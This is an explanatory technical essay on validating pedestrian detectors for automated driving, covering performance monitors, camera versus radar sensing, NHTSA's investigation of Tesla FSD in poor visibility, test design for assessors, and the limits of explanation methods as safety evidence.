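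The monitor was tested on 2,693 photographs of people from the COCO collection, with its alarm threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs the monitor accepted. In the photographs accepted by three methods that look for unfamiliar images, it found only about 65%. This is unsurprising, because the test photographs resemble the ones the detector was trained on, and it can miss people in familiar scenes too.

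The detector still finds 643 of every 1,000 people. The rise from 64.3% to 84.5% comes from the monitor setting aside images that contain many of the people the detector misses. What happens to a pedestrian in a rejected image depends on what the car does next.

The monitor's lead was much smaller on pictures unlike its training data. In rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 68.3% in those accepted by the best of the three methods that look for unfamiliar images. The detector therefore still missed about 29% of the people in images the monitor had accepted as safe. Averaged over six kinds of unusual picture, the monitor led by 34.2% to 32.8%, and it was behind on sketches and handmade figures.

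Crowded images may also be more likely to have an unsafe label in the training data, because an image counts as unsafe if the detector misses anyone in it. If the detector misses each person 10% of the time, independently, an image of one person is unsafe 10% of the time and an image of ten people is unsafe 65% of the time. A monitor could do well on COCO partly by raising an alarm for crowded images, which would not help with one pedestrian on a foggy road. The fictional team should test such a monitor on images of single pedestrians before using it.

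### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

If fog hides the pedestrian from the camera, the car needs another sensor to detect her. Some carmakers and robotaxi companies combine cameras with radar, lidar or both. Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021.

Adding other types of sensors can help because they fail for different reasons. Radio waves pass through fog that scatters visible light, so a radar may still detect an object when the camera image is uniformly grey. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* makes this argument and adds that modern cars already use radar for functions such as adaptive cruise control. It also claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, but this is more accurate for radar, because lidar uses light and also loses range in fog.

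Jalopnik quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, giving two reasons for dropping radar. The first was that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). The second was that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

The first reason can hold for a real system, though not for an ideal one, which could ignore the radar whenever it added only noise. Suppose a radar finds the pedestrian in 70% of foggy frames, and its misses are independent of the camera's. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it responds in 82% of those frames (1 − 0.6 × 0.3). If it brakes only when both do, it responds in 28%, which is worse than the 40% it achieves with the camera alone. Braking for either sensor finds more people, but it also adds the radar's false alarms, such as reflections from a bridge, to the camera's.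 Whether radar helps therefore depends on how the software combines the sensors. Detection alone also isn't enough. The radar on Uber's car in Tempe detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her.

The comparison with human eyes supports camera-only driving less strongly in fog than in general. People also see badly in fog, and careful drivers slow down because they notice this. A camera-only car can do the same if it detects that its cameras no longer show enough. The US investigation of Tesla is about the ability to detect this.

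### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA opened the investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the defect suspected at that stage as FSD's failure to react appropriately to such conditions.

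By the time NHTSA completed this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed down the suspected defect. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes it as a failure of Tesla's "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla had introduced that system when it began phasing out radar. NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

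Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. An earlier warning could have given the driver time to brake, but it would not have helped the cameras detect the vehicle ahead.

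Tesla also says a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. If the technique uses detail from the camera chip that ordinary image processing discards, it gives the network new information and could help a great deal. But it can't recover a pedestrian's outline if dense fog kept that outline from reaching the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the technique and a list of the cars that have it.

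Tesla defends the system's overall safety by citing its crash rates, which Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) summarises. Cars using FSD travel between 5.1 and 5.7 million miles per major collision (one that deploys an airbag). Tesla estimates about 699,000 miles for the average US car. The fairer comparison is with Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking on, which travel about 2.1 million miles per major collision. This comparison reduces FSD's advantage from roughly seven times to between 2.4 and 2.7 times.

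Even the fairer comparison averages over all conditions, so FSD could be better than manual driving on most days and worse in fog. Drivers may also switch it off when they can't see well, and they prevent some crashes by taking over, so the figures measure the system and its drivers together. A crash rate can't be calculated from NHTSA's nine crashes either, because nobody has published how far FSD drives in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

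The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six more crashes may be related.

NHTSA (2026) has since moved to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can pursue a recall. It is examining whether FSD detects the degradation and alerts the driver in time to respond. In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due on 12 August. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as still under way after a crash in mid-October.

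The outcome may not settle the argument about cameras, because satisfying NHTSA on this point could depend on whether a car gives timely warnings rather than on whether it has radar. However, one of NHTSA's requests concerns an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

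### What an assessor should ask for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a useful model for judging whether a remedy worked. For two versions of Tesla's software for recognising poor visibility, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each. It asks how often the software was right and wrong, with false alarms and misses counted separately, and which threshold triggers an alarm. If Tesla changed the threshold, it must say when and why. NHTSA also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition.

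Tesla also has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Even an accurate warning is of little use if it comes one second before impact, when a car at 60 km/h is 17 metres away. NHTSA asks too which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

An assessor of the fictional team's retrained detector should first ask what result the team had agreed to accept, and when. Suppose the team wrote down before retraining that the detector must find at least 80% of pedestrians 40 metres away in fog, with 95% confidence. On 150 new foggy approaches, using one frame from each, it finds 132, or 88%. The lower confidence limit is about 83%, so it passes. Had the team chosen the threshold afterwards, it could have picked any figure that the detector happened to reach. (Whether 80% is safe enough is a separate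 question, which depends on the rest of the car.)

The approaches have to be new because repeated testing on the same ones favours lucky results. Suppose the team trains ten versions of the detector, each of which really finds 80% of pedestrians in fog, and tests them all on 150 approaches. If their results vary independently, the best version will typically appear to find about 85%. The team can use those approaches to choose a version, but it needs others to measure how good that version is. Tesla's estimate that its update might have affected three of nine crashes has a similar weakness, because it covers only crashes Tesla already knew about and doesn't measure how often the update gives a timely warning in new cases.

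The assessor should then look for conditions in which the new detector is worse. Suppose retraining raises the success rate in fog from 40% to 88% but lowers it under a low sun from 90% to 70%. If 30% of frames have fog and 5% have a low sun, the overall rate rises from 78.5% to 91.9%, although the detector now misses three times as many pedestrians under a low sun.

To find such losses, the team runs both detectors on the same images and counts the pedestrians that only one of them finds. With 20 low-sun images, the new detector might lose four pedestrians and gain none, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two were equally good. With 100 such images, losing 20 and gaining none would leave no reasonable doubt that the new detector is worse in low sun. Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure of performance in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked how the company defines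 the term and whether the definition has changed.

The team also has to refit the reliability estimator, because the old one was fitted to the old detector. It would still predict a 40% success rate in fog, and the car would slow down more than necessary. The refitted estimator may also reveal a new group of conditions with many misses.

False alarms need the same attention as misses, because a team can reduce one by accepting more of the other. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any such trade-offs in updates meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change can make the system less annoying but the warning easier to miss, even if the software recognises fog as well as before.

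### The place of the result in the safety argument

A successful test is only one part of the argument that a car is safe. Burton and Herd's argument for a learned model includes claims about its input domain, known limits and data, and discovering a gap involving fog affects all three.

For the input domain, the team has to show that its specification now includes fog, down to a stated visibility, and explain how it looked for other missing conditions. For the known limits, it records that the detector still misses some people in fog and identifies what keeps those misses from causing harm, such as the lower speed. For the data, it gives the number of foggy approaches, days and roads in the training and test sets. These claims depend on one another. If the car slows down only when visibility falls below 300 metres, the team needs test data to show that the detector is good enough when visibility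 is just above 300 metres.

The team also has to connect the detector's error rate to harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* does this by checking whether the probability of a hazard stays below an acceptable limit in each set of conditions. The connection depends on speed, braking and the driver, so the team may have to revise it when any of these changes, even if the detector doesn't.

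### Explanations as evidence

Teams often add explanations of a model's behaviour to their evidence, such as a ranking of the conditions that affect it most. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) examined whether such outputs are the kind of evidence that the standards require. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, then judged whether the output of each of six kinds of method could in principle meet each criterion.

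One criterion is that the analysis must give a chain of cause and effect from a condition to hazardous behaviour. In the running example, fog lowers the contrast, the detector misses the pedestrian and the car doesn't brake. Shapley values produce only a ranked list, perhaps with fog first and distance second, and even an accurate list doesn't show what leads to what. A structural causal model can represent such a chain because it is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an estimated effect for each arrow.

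Each method received two points for meeting a criterion, one for meeting it partly and none for failing. For identifying hazards, structural causal models scored eight out of eight, and the best method that doesn't model causes scored three. Causal methods were also well ahead for managing data and investigating incidents. At the remaining four stages, including monitoring the car on the road, other methods did as well or better. In interpreting the standards, Priyadershi and colleagues took "causal" to mean the effect of deliberately changing something, and acknowledge that a looser reading would produce criteria that favour causal methods less.

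An explanation can have the right form and still be wrong, as their own experiment shows. They took 1,996 real driving clips, added seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths, and measured how much the path planned by a driving model changed. A structural causal model fitted to the results linked only brightness, darkness and image noise to changes in the path. The other four disturbances (fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor) were missing from its diagram. But a simple comparison of the clips with and without each disturbance found an effect for all seven.

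The simple comparison thus identified fog, which the method with the highest score on the criteria overlooked. Since the researchers had added the disturbances themselves, the comparison already measured the effect of a deliberate change, as the fictional team's simulated runs with and without fog do. A diagram may still help the team work out how fog leads to a missed pedestrian, but the team should test each arrow by making a deliberate change and measuring its effect.

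Even when explanations are correct, they can reveal faults but can't show that there are none. A heat map might show that the detector recognised a pedestrian by the lamp post next to her, which gives the team something to fix. But if 300 heat maps all highlight the pedestrian, the detector may still rely on something else in fog. A readable tree has the same limitation, because it can reveal only weak regions defined by the conditions in its table.

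Neither tests nor heat maps can prove that a model has no faults. But if the model succeeds on enough randomly chosen foggy approaches, an assessor can calculate an upper limit on its miss rate in fog of that kind. No similar calculation exists for heat maps, even if 300 of them look sensible. The assessor can use heat maps to decide what to test next, but should not accept them in place of the tests.
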